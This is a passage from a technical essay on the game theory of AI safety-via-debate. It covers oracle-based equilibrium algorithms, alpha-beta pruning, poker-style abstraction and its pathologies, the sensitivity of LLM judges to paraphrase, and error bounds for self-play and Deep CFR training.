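up to logarithmic factors. They also prove that no algorithm using the same oracles can do better than order √N on every game, even if it only has to estimate the value to within 1/4. Without the best-response oracle, the best possible time is of order N. So a perfect best-reply model reduces the work for the one-speech debate from about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ steps to about 10²⁵⁰⁰. The logarithmic factors change the exponent by a dozen or so, which makes no difference here. On a computer that can perform 10³⁰ steps, the oracle raises the longest solvable speech from about 6 tokens to about 12.

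The remaining difficulty is that Bob can adapt. If he always drew his speeches from the same distribution, Alice could collect a few million examples, call the oracle once, and have a nearly best reply to whatever he said next. Hazan and Koren emphasise that, with an oracle, learning takes time of order ln N against a fixed source of data but √N against an adaptive opponent.

In their algorithm, Alice uses the oracle after each round to find the current leader, which is the speech that would have done best against everything Bob has said so far. She can do badly if she always uses the latest leader, because the lead may keep switching between two speeches. But if only √N different speeches ever lead, she can run a version of multiplicative weights on just the recent leaders.

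To handle games in which more than √N speeches lead at some point, Alice starts by drawing a random sample of slightly more than √N speeches. The sample very probably includes one of the √N speeches whose last round in the lead comes latest, although she doesn't know which. Until that speech leads for the last time, she can do nearly as well as the leader by running multiplicative weights on her sample. After that, fewer than √N different speeches can still lead, so she can switch to tracking leaders. Another copy of multiplicative weights chooses between the two methods, so she doesn't have to know when to switch.

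### Why perfect replies can lead nowhere

The proof of the lower bound begins with a hill-climbing problem. A landscape has N places, each with log₂ N neighbours, and every place except the summit has a higher neighbour. An algorithm can measure the height of one place at a time, and it must find out whether the summit's height is even or odd. David Aldous studied this problem in 1983. Scott Aaronson later strengthened the result, which is that on some landscapes any algorithm has to measure about √N places.

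Hazan and Koren turn the landscape into a game in which Alice and Bob each name a place, and whoever names the higher one wins. If they both name the summit, Alice wins with probability 1/4 or 3/4, depending on whether its height is even or odd. Both players naming the summit is an equilibrium, so anyone who can estimate the value of the game closely enough can tell whether the summit's height is even or odd.

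A best-response oracle provides almost no new information here, so the √N bound still applies. Given a list of places that doesn't include the summit, the oracle only has to return one that is higher than all of them, and it can find one by checking the neighbours of the places on the list. An algorithm could have measured those neighbours itself. In a debate with this structure, Alice and Bob could each keep getting speeches that beat everything the other had tried, and both could go on improving for an astronomical number of rounds without reaching the best speech.

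The summit is also a best reply to any list, so an oracle that returned it would solve the game at once. But Hazan and Koren's definition allows the oracle to break ties in any way, so it may return a different best reply. Training a debater to beat a fixed set of opponents has the same problem. Many speeches may beat all of them, and the reward doesn't favour the one that would also beat opponents not yet in the set.

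Their second construction gives a similar bound on the time needed to keep regret low. It divides the N speeches into √N topics of √N speeches each, with one good speech hidden in each topic. A good speech succeeds against the good speeches from its own topic and all earlier ones, and every other speech fails. Bob goes through the topics in order, giving the good speech from each. When Alice asks the oracle, it can always answer with the latest good speech on her own list, which fails against the good speech from Bob's next topic. To do better, she has to search through a topic he hasn't reached yet.

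Hazan and Koren's theorem is about computing time, although Chen and colleagues summarise it as a lower bound of order √N on regret. Multiplicative weights has a total regret of only about √(T ln N) after T rounds, which is consistent with the theorem because each round takes N steps.

The theorem also assumes that the algorithm can query the judge and the oracle but can't look inside them. Someone with the judge's program and a fast solver for every NP problem could do far better. In 2005, Lance Fortnow and colleagues gave a randomised algorithm that uses such a solver to find near-equilibria of succinct games in polynomial time, when each player makes one hidden move. An NP solver can find a best reply to a short list of speeches, and it can also help draw a nearly random sample from all the speeches that meet some condition. A best-response oracle is much less useful in the worst case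 because it returns only one speech at a time.

### Adding noise to the oracle

In 2005, Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala published a method called "follow the perturbed leader", which gets useful randomness out of a program that only finds the best option. Alice totals what each speech would have scored so far, adds a random bonus to each sum, and uses the speech with the highest result.

This works very well when the options share parts. A driver who chooses a route every day may have exponentially many routes, but she only needs to add a random number to the length of each road. An ordinary shortest-path program then finds the perturbed leader. A similar method would work in a debate if the judge scored each of Alice's tokens separately. Alice would need a random number for each possible token in each position, or 100 million in total.

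Chen and colleagues use the idea without assuming that speeches share parts. Their smooth oracle adds a separate random number to each of the N totals and returns the speech with the highest sum. With one call to this oracle per round, Alice's regret over T rounds is on the order of √(T ln N), as with multiplicative weights.

Their own algorithm also limits internal regret, which is how much a player would have gained by replacing every use of one speech with another. In each round, it draws T × ln(T/δ) sets of random numbers, where δ is the acceptable probability of failure, and calls the oracle once for each set. Each call returns a replacement rule, such as "say B wherever you would have said A". The algorithm averages these rules and plays a mixed strategy that the averaged rule leaves nearly unchanged. Limiting internal regret matters in games where the players' interests partly coincide,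 but in a zero-sum debate, as Chen and colleagues note, low ordinary regret is enough.

The table compares the methods when each debater gives one speech of 1,000 tokens, with ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, ignoring constants and most logarithmic factors.

| Method | Oracle | Rounds | Work per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplicative weights | None | 4.6 million | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ weights to update |
| Hazan and Koren | Best response | About 10²⁵⁰⁰ | A few steps |
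| Follow the perturbed leader | Smooth | 4.6 million | 1 call |
| Chen and colleagues | Smooth | 4.6 million | 92 million calls, plus further computation |

The last two rows depend on a very demanding oracle, so they are less feasible than they look. The oracle needs a random number for each of 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible texts. A program could calculate each number from the text itself using a scrambling function, so it wouldn't have to store them, but finding the highest total would still be hard.

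With the settings that Chen and colleagues use for follow the perturbed leader, the average bonus is worth about 20 wins. The largest of the 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ bonuses is worth about 230,000 wins, or 0.05 per round over the 4.6 million rounds. The bonuses follow no pattern, so finding a text with a very large one is like finding the password. A search that examined a billion texts would typically find no bonus above about 400 wins, or 0.0001 per round. Bonuses that small would hardly affect the choice of speech, so Alice would in effect be using the ordinary oracle again.

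Limiting what Bob can do makes the noise easier to produce. *Smoothed Online Learning is as Easy as Statistical Learning* (Block, Dagan and colleagues, 2022) studies prediction when the inputs can't concentrate on a few cases. In a debate, this would mean choosing a reference distribution over Bob's speeches, such as the output of a language model, and forbidding him from making any speech more than 1/σ times as likely as it is under the reference. Alice can then create the noise by drawing speeches from the reference, giving them random weights, and adding them to the list she submits to an ordinary oracle. She needs only one oracle call per round and never has to go through all N speeches.

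Block and colleagues also show that the computing time must grow at least as fast as 1/√σ. This lower bound is small when σ is 0.01, but Bob can then make a speech at most 100 times as likely as the reference does, so he can't commit to a particular one. At 1 bit per token, the reference gives a typical speech of 1,000 tokens a probability of about 10⁻³⁰¹. For Bob to give that speech every time, σ would have to be about 10⁻³⁰¹, and the lower bound would be about 10¹⁵⁰ steps.

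### An experiment with noisy debaters

Chen and colleagues also tested whether noise helps in actual debates. Between December 2023 and January 2024, they ran debates on 100 questions from the easier part of QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages. They used gpt-3.5-turbo-16k as both debaters and as the judge. One debater argued for the correct answer and the other for the most tempting wrong one. Only the debaters could read the passage. After each of up to five rounds, the judge gave a probability for each answer and could choose one or ask for more debate.

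The experiment had four conditions. In the control, every model always picked its most probable next token. In the second, the researchers added random noise to the judge's probabilities before showing them to the debaters. In the third, the debaters sampled their tokens at a temperature of 0.8. The fourth combined both kinds of noise. The judge chose the correct answer more often in all three noisy conditions than in the control, but the difference was statistically significant only for the combination (p = 0.045, one-tailed). This is weak evidence, because a standard correction for comparing three conditions against the control would require p to be below about 0.017.

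The experiment also doesn't test the theorem. The researchers measured how often the judge was right, not how much either debater could have gained by changing strategy. They didn't train the debaters, and nothing suggests that GPT-3.5 was finding best replies.

Sampling at a temperature above zero partly resembles a smooth oracle. A language model gives each possible next token a score. One way to sample is to add a random number from the Gumbel distribution to each score and pick the token with the highest result. This is equivalent to picking tokens with probabilities proportional to e^score, a fact that Chen and colleagues also use in their proofs. But in the theorem, a text's score is its total winnings against everything the opponent has said, while a language model's scores reflect its predictions of the next token. If the model would almost never write a particular strong argument,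 sampling at a temperature of 0.8 won't produce it either, because any temperature below 1 makes unlikely tokens even less likely.

The noise on the judge's probabilities doesn't match the theorem either. Each debater saw one random change to the judge's opinion of the debate so far, but a smooth oracle needs a separate random number for each text the debater might write next.

Training could, in principle, produce a debater that samples from the multiplicative weights distribution without ever listing the texts. Suppose the debater's reward includes a bonus for being unpredictable, measured by the entropy of its output. If training found the exact optimum against a list of past opponents, the debater would write each text with probability proportional to exp(score/c), where c is a constant. That is the distribution multiplicative weights would use. But to reach that optimum, training would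 have to find the winning texts, including any password, and the theorem gives no reason to think it can.

### What changes with several turns

ln N has been manageable so far because each debater speaks once, without hearing the other. If Alice instead writes 500 tokens and Bob replies with 500, Bob has 10²⁵⁰⁰ to the power of 10²⁵⁰⁰ pure strategies. The natural logarithm of that number is about 6 × 10²⁵⁰³, so multiplicative weights would need around 10²⁵⁰⁶ rounds. When debaters take turns, the number of pure strategies grows doubly exponentially with the length of the speeches, so its logarithm still grows exponentially. The guarantee would therefore be impractical even if a smooth oracle answered instantly.

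The ten-word debate has the same problem on a small scale. At ε = 0.05, the formula gives about 190,000 rounds, while backward induction takes only 1,023 comparisons.

A neural network can represent one of Bob's plans compactly, because it only has to produce a reply once it has seen Alice's speech, but it can't represent most of the possible plans. A network with a trillion parameters of 16 bits each has at most 2 to the power of 1.6 × 10¹³ settings. If the game included only plans that such a network can carry out, ln N would be at most about 10¹³, and the guarantee would require about 4 × 10¹⁵ rounds. That number is enormous, but it no longer grows exponentially with the length of the debate. The method would still require a smooth oracle that finds the best network in every round, and the resulting strategy would be safe only against opponents that such a network could represent.

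Another option is to ask the model for the best next statement instead of a whole plan. If "best" assumes that both sides play perfectly afterwards, the model has already solved the game. If "best" means best against a particular opponent, the model is a best-response oracle again, and the debaters still have to combine its answers into an equilibrium.

### When only one debater has many options

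The problem becomes easier if one side has a short list of moves. Suppose Alice can write anything, while Bob must choose from 20 prepared objections without seeing her speech. *Polynomial-Time Computation of Exact Φ-Equilibria in Polyhedral Games* (Farina and Pipis, 2024) shows how to find an exact equilibrium strategy for the side with exponentially many options, here Alice. The method needs only a "good-enough-response" oracle, not a best-response oracle. Given a mixture of objections, the oracle must return a speech that earns at least the value of the game against it.

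Their method works like this:

1. The algorithm searches for a mixture of objections that would hold Alice below the value of the game. No such mixture exists, but it searches anyway.
2. Whenever it considers a mixture, the oracle returns a speech that earns at least the value against it. This rules out that mixture and many others.
3. After a number of steps polynomial in the size of Bob's side, the algorithm has ruled out every mixture. It keeps the speeches that the oracle returned along the way.
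4. Bob has no mixture that holds all of these speeches below the value. By the minimax theorem, some mixture of the speeches must therefore guarantee Alice the value, and a small linear program finds it.

The final strategy mixes at most about as many speeches as Bob has objections.

An approximate equilibrium is even easier to find. Bob can use multiplicative weights on his 20 objections while Alice gives a best reply to his current mixture in each round. At ε = 0.05, this takes about 1,200 rounds. With a million objections, it would take about 5,500 rounds, although each would require a million verdicts from the judge. So a best-reply model would make this kind of debate solvable, even if Alice's speech were thousands of tokens long.

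But ordinary debate doesn't fit these conditions, because both sides write freely. Farina and Pipis also assume that the value of the game is known. The value is zero in a symmetric debate like Kovařík and Carey's, but Bob then has as many options as Alice. Shortening only Bob's list of options breaks the symmetry. The algorithm would then have to try different guesses for the value, and the oracle would have to report reliably when no speech was good enough.

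Restricting Bob to short messages isn't enough either. In the debate about a long computation, he only says "first half" or "second half". But he chooses after reading what Alice has written, so a full plan for him has to cover everything she might write.

To make Bob's side small, designers would have to fix the list of objections in advance and stop him from adapting them to Alice's speech. Her strategy would then be safe only against the listed objections. Irving and colleagues wanted a second debater because some flaws are too subtle for people to notice, and designers can't list objections they haven't thought of.

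## Can the tree be shrunk without changing the answer?

Limiting a debate to a fixed list of objections turns it into a smaller game that is easier to solve. Whether this helps depends on what the smaller game's solution implies about the original game. Some reductions leave the solution unchanged, but others change it, sometimes by an amount that nobody can calculate.

### Merging transcripts

Suppose two unfinished transcripts allow the same next moves, and the judge would give them the same verdict after every possible continuation. A solver can then work out the value of one and reuse it for the other, as the checkers and Othello programs did.

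For some judges, merging transcripts would make even long debates easy to solve. A judge might add or subtract a fixed number of points for each token, regardless of context, and keep a running total between 0 and 100. Two transcripts of equal length with equal totals are then interchangeable. A debate of 1,000 tokens has only about 100,000 distinct positions, and trying every token at each position takes about 10¹⁰ steps. Far fewer transcripts can be merged if the judge remembers the whole argument.

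Symmetry also allows exact merging, as with suits in poker. In a symmetric debate, one could merge transcripts that differ only by swapping Alice and Bob, but this would only halve a tree with something like 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ leaves. Reducing it to 10²⁰ leaves would require groups of interchangeable transcripts to contain 10⁴⁹⁸⁰ transcripts on average.

Paraphrases are rarely interchangeable, even though they come in enormous groups. If Alice writes "two weeks", Bob can quote her exact words, and that quotation would be false in a transcript where she wrote "fourteen days". Merging the two transcripts exactly would require translating all the later speeches to match, and the judge would have to respond identically to both versions. A human judge may find one wording slightly clearer or more confident, and a neural network computes different numbers for different tokens. Any difference in the probability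 of winning makes the merge inexact.

Rewording a request to an AI judge can change its verdict. *JudgeSense* (2026) tested 25 model judges and found that their verdicts agreed less when a request was reworded than when the same request was repeated. Agreement fell on all four tasks, by 0.181 on the worst affected and 0.057 on the next. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) also reports low consistency across paraphrased prompts that human annotators considered highly equivalent. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), a judge was more stable, giving the same verdict on 275 of 299 conversations after its instructions were changed.

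Those experiments varied the judge's instructions, whereas *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) paraphrased the material being judged, which is closer to debate. Two models tried to find the faulty step in each of 285 records. After the researchers reworded the reasoning at that step, GPT-4.1's accuracy went from 61.1% to 62.5% and Claude Sonnet 5's from 58.6% to 58.9%, and both changes could easily be chance. That is good evidence that paraphrasing often matters little. But individual verdicts can flip in both directions while accuracy stays level, and a merge is exact only if no verdict flips.

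Merging paraphrases, even perfectly, would leave a branch for each distinct point a debater could make. If a debate has 50 sentences and each could make any of 1,000 points, there are still 10¹⁵⁰ possible transcripts.

### Skipping branches that cannot matter

When moves are public, a solver can leave some branches unexamined and still get the exact value. In the vacation debate, Alice can secure a 0.4 probability of winning by raising the passport. Suppose the solver has established this and now considers her other objection, the crowded beaches. It first tries Bob's reply about February, where her probability of winning is 0.2. It can skip his other reply, because Bob can already hold her below 0.4 on this branch. The solver therefore finds the value of the game from three leaves instead of four.

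This method is called alpha-beta pruning. The solver keeps track of two numbers, alpha and beta, which are the best results each side has secured so far. How much it can prune depends on the order of the search. If the solver had tried Bob's weaker reply first, it would have needed all four leaves.

With b moves at each turn and n turns, the Chessprogramming Wiki gives the smallest possible number of leaves as

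b^⌈n/2⌉ + b^⌊n/2⌋ − 1,

where the brackets round n/2 up and down. For the ten-word debate, that is 63 leaves instead of 1,024. For a debate of 1,000 tokens, it is about 2 × 10²⁵⁰⁰ instead of 10⁵⁰⁰⁰. In effect, pruning takes the square root of the tree, so a computer that could solve a 6-token debate might now manage about 12 tokens.

The solver reaches this minimum only if it tries the best move first at every position that matters, which it can't do reliably without already knowing the solution. *An analysis of alpha-beta pruning* (Moore and Knuth, 1975) is an early study of this minimal tree. Board-game programs have come within 50% of its size by guessing well which moves to try first, and a language model could make such guesses in a debate. But better guesses can't shrink the minimal tree itself, because proving the value of the game still requires a reply to everything either debater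 might write.

### Simplifying the game, as in poker

Poker researchers shrink games by abstraction, which means solving a simplified game and using its solution in the original. An information abstraction groups situations and makes a player act the same way throughout each group. An action abstraction removes some legal moves.

In *Lossless abstraction of imperfect information games*, Gilpin and Sandholm present GameShrink, an algorithm that shrinks a game without loss by merging strategically equivalent signals, such as cards. They prove that any Nash equilibrium of the smaller game converts easily into one of the original. According to *Automated Construction of Bounded-Loss Imperfect-Recall Abstractions in Extensive-Form Games* (2018), lossless abstraction made it possible to solve Rhode Island hold'em, a poker game with 3.1 billion nodes, but was too restrictive for larger games. It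 would help even less with a public debate, where chance deals no private cards and the tree's size comes from the players' moves.

Lossy abstraction goes further by treating similar things as identical. A program might group hands with similar chances of winning and consider only two or three bet sizes. If an opponent bets five chips and the program's simplified game only includes a bet of four, it treats the five as a four. In a debate, Alice would be doing the same if she matched an unfamiliar objection to the nearest one on her list and answered that instead.

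In *Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games*, Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues (2009) tested whether a more detailed abstraction gives a better strategy. They used Leduc hold'em, which has a six-card deck and is small enough to solve exactly. They measured each strategy's exploitability, which is how much it loses, relative to the value of the game, against an opponent who responds to it perfectly.

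In one abstraction, neither player could distinguish a jack from a queen in their own hand. The first player's strategy had an exploitability of 272.2 thousandths of a small bet per hand. When the researchers let both players distinguish all three ranks, the exploitability rose to 359.9. Choosing a different equilibrium of this finer game could lower it only to 357.7.

Adding moves could also make a strategy more exploitable. In a no-limit version, a strategy from a game with only all-in bets had an exploitability of 238.0. When both players could also bet the size of the pot, exploitability rose to 373.3, although with four bet sizes it fell to 94.0.

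A small example from Waugh and colleagues explains why this happens. The table gives the row player's payoffs:

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| B | 7 | 10 | 5 | 6 |

Suppose the abstraction allows the row player only B and the opponent only c. The solution is to play B, which earns at least 5 even in the full game. If the abstraction also allows A, the row player switches to it completely, because A earns 8 against c. But in the full game the opponent can answer A with d, and the row player then earns nothing. The extra option lets the row player exploit a weakness that the real opponent doesn't have.

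In a debate, giving Alice more arguments can make her strategy worse if the arguments available to Bob don't include the right rebuttals. *Imperfect-Recall Abstractions with Bounds in Games* (2014) explains that this kind of pathology can't occur when there is only one agent.

### Letting a model write the menu

If a language model proposes ten speeches at each turn, a six-turn debate has a million possible transcripts. Backward induction can solve it with just under a million comparisons, and in the best case alpha-beta pruning needs verdicts on only 1,999 of the transcripts. The speeches can be any length, so the size of the tree no longer depends on the length of the debate in tokens.

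Gemp, Patel and colleagues (2024) used an even shorter list of moves in *Steering Language Models with Game-Theoretic Solvers*, first circulated as *States as Strings as Strategies*. In their debates, each move is an instruction to argue by logic, authority or emotion. A language model turns the instruction into a speech, another model scores the debate, and counterfactual regret minimisation finds a strategy for choosing instructions.

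Across 200 generated debate games with scores of 0 or 1, switching from an uninstructed model to the solver's strategy gained a debater 0.106 on average. When both debaters used the solver's strategy, the average gain from deviating was only 0.024. But this figure covers only deviations to other choices on the menu, not to everything a debater could write. The menu's labels were also imprecise. When the researchers asked the larger of their two models to identify the style behind its own messages, it was right 47% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing.

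Gemp and colleagues also expand the menu, using a method called policy-space response oracles. It solves the game with the current menu, looks for a new instruction that does well against the solution, adds it, and repeats. In a fruit-trading game, the method added "angry", "relaxed" and "enthusiastic" to the original tones. It can't add a strong option that the model never generates as a candidate. The researchers acknowledge that a finite number of such steps can't explore all of language.

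In *Learning Strategic Language Agents in the Werewolf Game*, Xu, Gu and colleagues (2025) studied a game in which players with secret roles talk, accuse each other and vote. They had a model generate many speeches, converted the speeches into vectors that represent their meaning, and grouped nearby vectors into a finite menu of strategies. They then solved the simplified game with a neural-network version of counterfactual regret minimisation, trained the model towards the solution, and used the trained model to generate a new menu.

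After three rounds, the model's win rate had risen from 54% to 73% as the werewolves and from 18% to 27% as the villagers. The opponent was always the final version of the same system. Xu and colleagues warn that a player who has learned to play well with a limited set of speeches may still be easy to exploit with a speech outside that set.

Li and Huang (2026) could test for this kind of weakness in *Abstraction Agent* because they used poker endgames small enough to compute an exact best reply. GPT-5.5 read the rules, proposed strategic features such as how vulnerable a hand is, and scored each hand on them. A standard algorithm then grouped the hands. With 20 groups, the resulting strategy was 1.28 times as exploitable as one based on a standard measure of hand strength. With 100 groups, it was only 0.38 times as exploitable. So a model can produce a useful abstraction, and a finer one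 sometimes helps. Two weaker models did worse than the standard measure even with 100 groups, and the researchers could tell only because they could check the strategies against the full game.

### A rebuttal missing from the menu

Return to the debate with two arguments and two rebuttals, and suppose there is a third rebuttal that the model didn't propose:

| | Rebuttal 1 | Rebuttal 2 | Rebuttal 3 (not on the menu) |
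|---|---|---|---|
| Argument 1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Argument 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The solver returns a value of about 0.58, and within the menu neither player can gain by deviating. The true value is 0.1, because Bob can always use the third rebuttal. Bob's strategy is the weak one, because it lets Alice win 58% of the time when he could have held her to 10%. No strategy would guarantee Alice more than 0.1, so hers is not at fault. If Alice's arguments are false, they will usually persuade a judge watching this debate, even though a decisive rebuttal exists.

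Brown and Sandholm explain in *Simultaneous Abstraction and Equilibrium Finding in Games* that it is hard to know which moves to include in an abstraction without solving the game, but solving the game is infeasible unless some moves are left out. In their work on subgame solving, they also adapted a method of improving a strategy during play so that it can respond to moves outside the abstraction. A debater could use a similar method to answer an unexpected speech, but it wouldn't help Bob think of the third rebuttal, or help Alice once he had used it.

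### Restricting only one debater

A menu can still give a valid guarantee if it restricts only one player. If Alice is limited to her two arguments but Bob can write anything, the solver has to take the third rebuttal into account, and it correctly reports 0.1. In general, Alice can secure the reported probability of winning in the full game, because the calculation covers everything Bob could do. She might do better with an argument outside her menu, so the result is a lower bound on the true value. Restricting Bob and leaving Alice free gives an upper bound.

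Waugh and colleagues prove that if the opponent is unrestricted, refining a player's own abstraction never makes the resulting strategy more exploitable. In Leduc hold'em, a player who couldn't distinguish any of the three ranks in her own hand had an exploitability of 219.3 when the solver left her opponent unrestricted. This was lower than the 359.9 from a much more detailed abstraction that restricted both players.

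*Game of Thought* (Cui, Ling and Ng, 2026) applies a one-sided restriction to a language game, a version of Twenty Questions. An adversary picks an item from a known list, and at each turn a language model proposes three questions for the questioner to choose from. Only the questioner's choices are restricted, so the exact solution of the restricted game can't overstate how well a questioner could do with all possible questions. The program approximates that solution by looking three questions ahead and estimating the rest. On a list of 136 items, it needed 10.2 questions in the worst case with GPT-4.1, compared with 13.8 when the model chose questions without a solver.

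The guarantee can still be poor. In another test, Cui and colleagues made one item 100 times as important as each of the others, so the best opening was to ask about that item directly. Their method found this strategy when they added the question to the menu, and did much worse without it.

This approach is feasible in Twenty Questions because the adversary chooses from a short list of items. Even so, building the complete tree for 25 items took five to six hours. In a 1,000-token debate, Alice's menu keeps her side of the tree small, but checking her guarantee still requires finding Bob's best reply among all 10²⁵⁰⁰ token sequences he might write.

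If each debater gave one hidden speech, an exact best-response oracle would make this as manageable as the debate with 20 prepared objections. A trained model that finds good replies is not an adequate substitute. If its reply to Alice's strategy holds her to 0.3, that strategy can't guarantee her more than 0.3, but a better reply might hold her to 0.1.

### What would make a menu safe

To limit a menu's error without searching for every best reply, designers need to know something about the judge. Suppose every possible speech has a stand-in on the menu, and replacing any speech with its stand-in never changes Alice's probability of winning by more than δ, whatever the rest of the transcript contains.

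Alice can then follow the menu's solution, responding to each of Bob's speeches as if he had given its stand-in. Bob speaks three times in a six-turn debate, so the real transcript differs from the one she planned for in at most three speeches. Each difference lowers her payoff by at most δ, so she can guarantee herself at least the menu's value minus 3δ. Likewise, Bob can keep her payoff to at most the menu's value plus 3δ. If δ is 0.01, the menu's value is within 0.03 of the true value, and neither strategy has an exploitability above 0.06.

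The condition can be relaxed slightly, because a speech that is worse for its author than its stand-in does no harm. Each stand-in only has to be nearly as good for the author as the speech it replaces. But the third rebuttal fails even this weaker condition. Replacing it with rebuttal 1 raises Alice's chances against argument 2 from 0.1 to 0.8, and replacing it with rebuttal 2 raises her chances against argument 1 from 0.1 to 0.9. The smallest δ that works is 0.7, which makes the bound useless.

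*Imperfect-Recall Abstractions with Bounds in Games* mentions error bounds for several kinds of abstraction, including some for continuous sets of moves. Bet sizes have a natural distance, so one can ask how much the payoff changes when a bet changes by a dollar. No distance between texts is known to limit how much a judge's verdict changes. Two speeches that differ by the word "not" can have very similar embedding vectors yet argue for opposite conclusions.

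Researchers can test a judge's stability on samples. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), for example, includes a test of whether a judge gives a paraphrased response the same score. If 1,000 randomly chosen replacements all stay within δ, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of replacements drawn the same way would exceed δ. But the bound has to hold for every speech, because Bob needs only one exception.

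Designers could instead change the game so that the condition holds. A program could replace each speech with the nearest item on the menu and show the judge only that item. All speeches replaced by the same item would then be exactly equivalent, and the menu's solution would be correct for the new game. However, the judge would never see the third rebuttal, even if Bob thought of it.

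## What does self-play training achieve, and can its distance from equilibrium be measured?

Self-play can train a debater without a menu of speeches or a list of transcripts. It has produced superhuman programs for Go and Stratego without either. But self-play doesn't measure how far the resulting strategy is from equilibrium, and that distance is very hard to measure in a large game.

### A network instead of a table

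Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) relies on a table of regrets, the whole game tree and exact updates. In self-play training, a neural network takes the place of the table, a sample of played debates takes the place of the tree, and small changes to the network's weights take the place of exact updates. The most common approach, the policy gradient, repeats four steps:

1. The current model plays a batch of debates against itself.
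2. The judge scores each debate.
3. For each debater, the algorithm compares the score with the one it expected.
4. It adjusts the weights so that the tokens in better-than-expected speeches become more likely and the tokens in worse-than-expected speeches become less likely.

Changing the weights also alters the model's behaviour at positions it has never visited, and a debater depends on this. Suppose a training run includes a billion debates on the same question, and the model's text has 1 bit of entropy per token. A typical debate then shares its first 30 tokens with about one other. By the 40th token, it is almost certainly at a position that no other debate in the run has reached, so the model has to rely on what it learned from similar positions. This often works, but an update that improves the reply to one argument can also worsen the reply to another, and nobody will notice unless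 a later debate reaches that position.

The theorem behind CFR requires accurate regrets at every information set. An algorithm that only samples can get these right on average by giving extra weight to rare moves. Fiegel and colleagues start with an estimate that divides the result of each move by the probability that the player would make that move and all of its own earlier ones. For the last token of a 500-token speech at 1 bit per token, this multiplies the result by 2⁵⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁵⁰. The estimate varies too much to give good bounds that hold with high probability, so they add a small constant to the denominator, which makes the estimate more stable but slightly biased. Policy gradient methods leave out this weighting, so their updates are much less noisy, but CFR's theorem doesn't cover them.

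### Why the latest strategy can be a bad one

CFR's guarantee also applies to the average of the strategies it has used, whereas training usually keeps only the latest one. Rock-paper-scissors shows how much this can matter. Suppose a model plays against a copy of itself, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, and updates its probabilities by multiplicative weights with a learning rate of 1. It starts by playing rock half the time. Paper does well against that, so the model moves towards paper, then scissors, then back to rock. The last column shows how many points per game an opponent who knew the strategy could win.

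| Updates | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Best opponent's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 0.25 |
| 4 | 21.1% | 60.7% | 18.2% | 0.40 |
| 9 | 14.2% | 10.3% | 75.5% | 0.65 |
| 14 | 86.9% | 6.5% | 6.6% | 0.80 |

Every version of the model beats the one before it, but the model keeps getting easier to exploit, which means its individual strategies are moving away from equilibrium. Their average is still close to equilibrium. If the model picked one of its 15 strategies at random before each game, no opponent could gain more than 0.08 per game.

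Averaging strategies is awkward with neural networks because averaging two networks' weights doesn't average their strategies. Developers can instead save many old networks and pick one at random before each game, or train a separate network to imitate the average strategy. For a large language model, the first option means storing and running many copies, and the second adds another source of error.

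Another option is to stop the cycling. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, discuss a method called magnetic mirror descent, which chooses the next strategy π to maximise

E[q] − α × KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) × KL(π, πₜ).

Here E[q] is the expected payoff against the current opponent, πₜ is the current strategy, and KL measures how different two probability distributions are. The last term limits the size of each step. The middle term pulls the strategy towards a fixed reference ρ, such as choosing every move with equal probability. With α = 0 and η = 1, this is the update in the table. With α = 0.5, the strategy spirals inwards from the same starting point, and after 14 updates each probability is within one percentage point of a third.

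Rock-paper-scissors makes this method look better than it is, because playing every move equally often happens to be the equilibrium. In the debate with two arguments and two rebuttals, Alice should use argument 1 about 36% of the time, but with α = 0.5 the process settles at about 45%. This lowers the winning probability she can guarantee from 0.58 to 0.53. A smaller α reduces the error, but the steps must then also be smaller to keep the cycling from returning.

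In *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence*, Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2024) gave the first proof that a policy gradient method in self-play can approach such a regularised equilibrium in games with hidden information. "Best-iterate" means that at least one of the strategies produced during training gets close, but the last one may not. Finding one that does still requires measuring how good each strategy is.

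### A guarantee with an error term

Brown, Lerer and colleagues (2018) analyzed how CFR's guarantee changes when a network replaces the table. Their method, *Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, explores part of the tree each round, trying every move at one player's positions and sampling a single move everywhere else. It stores the regrets it finds in a large memory and trains a new network to predict them. Regret matching on those predictions gives the next round's strategy. At the end, the algorithm trains a separate network to imitate the average strategy.

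With ordinary CFR, average regret falls to zero as the number of rounds grows. With a network, Brown and colleagues prove that, with high probability, it falls to at most

4 × |Iᵢ| × √(|Aᵢ| × Δ × ε),

for a player with |Iᵢ| information sets, at most |Aᵢ| moves at each and a payoff range of Δ. The new quantity, ε, is how much the network's average squared error on the stored regrets exceeds the lowest error that any function could achieve. More rounds of play don't remove this term.

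The factor |Iᵢ| makes the bound very large. In the ten-word debate, Alice has 341 information sets with two moves each, and ε would have to be below about 7 trillionths to bring her bound down to 0.005. If Alice writes 500 tokens and Bob replies with 500, Bob has about 10⁴⁹⁹⁵ information sets, and his bound is uninformative unless ε is below about 10⁻⁹⁹⁹⁶. No training run will achieve that. The theorem therefore can't rule out that the debaters will play badly, though it doesn't imply that they will.

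Their method performed much better in experiments than the bound would suggest. They tested it on flop hold'em, a shortened form of limit hold'em with over a billion information sets, using a network with only 98,948 parameters. The game is small enough to compute how much a perfect opponent would win against the trained strategy. That opponent's winnings, summed over both seats, were 37 thousandths of a big blind per game, compared with 47 against the best earlier method based on neural networks.

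Some details of the method are less encouraging for debate. When Brown and colleagues kept updating one network instead of training a new one each round, exploitability ended up about 50% higher. When they kept only recent samples in memory, exploitability began to rise once the memory was full. Reinforcement learning for language models usually does both. The method also tries every move at one player's positions. This is feasible in poker, where a player has about three options, but a speech of just three tokens would require 10¹⁵ branches. Brown and colleagues suggest sampling single moves in games with so many options, which brings back the problem of enormous weights.

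### Games where exploitability can be calculated

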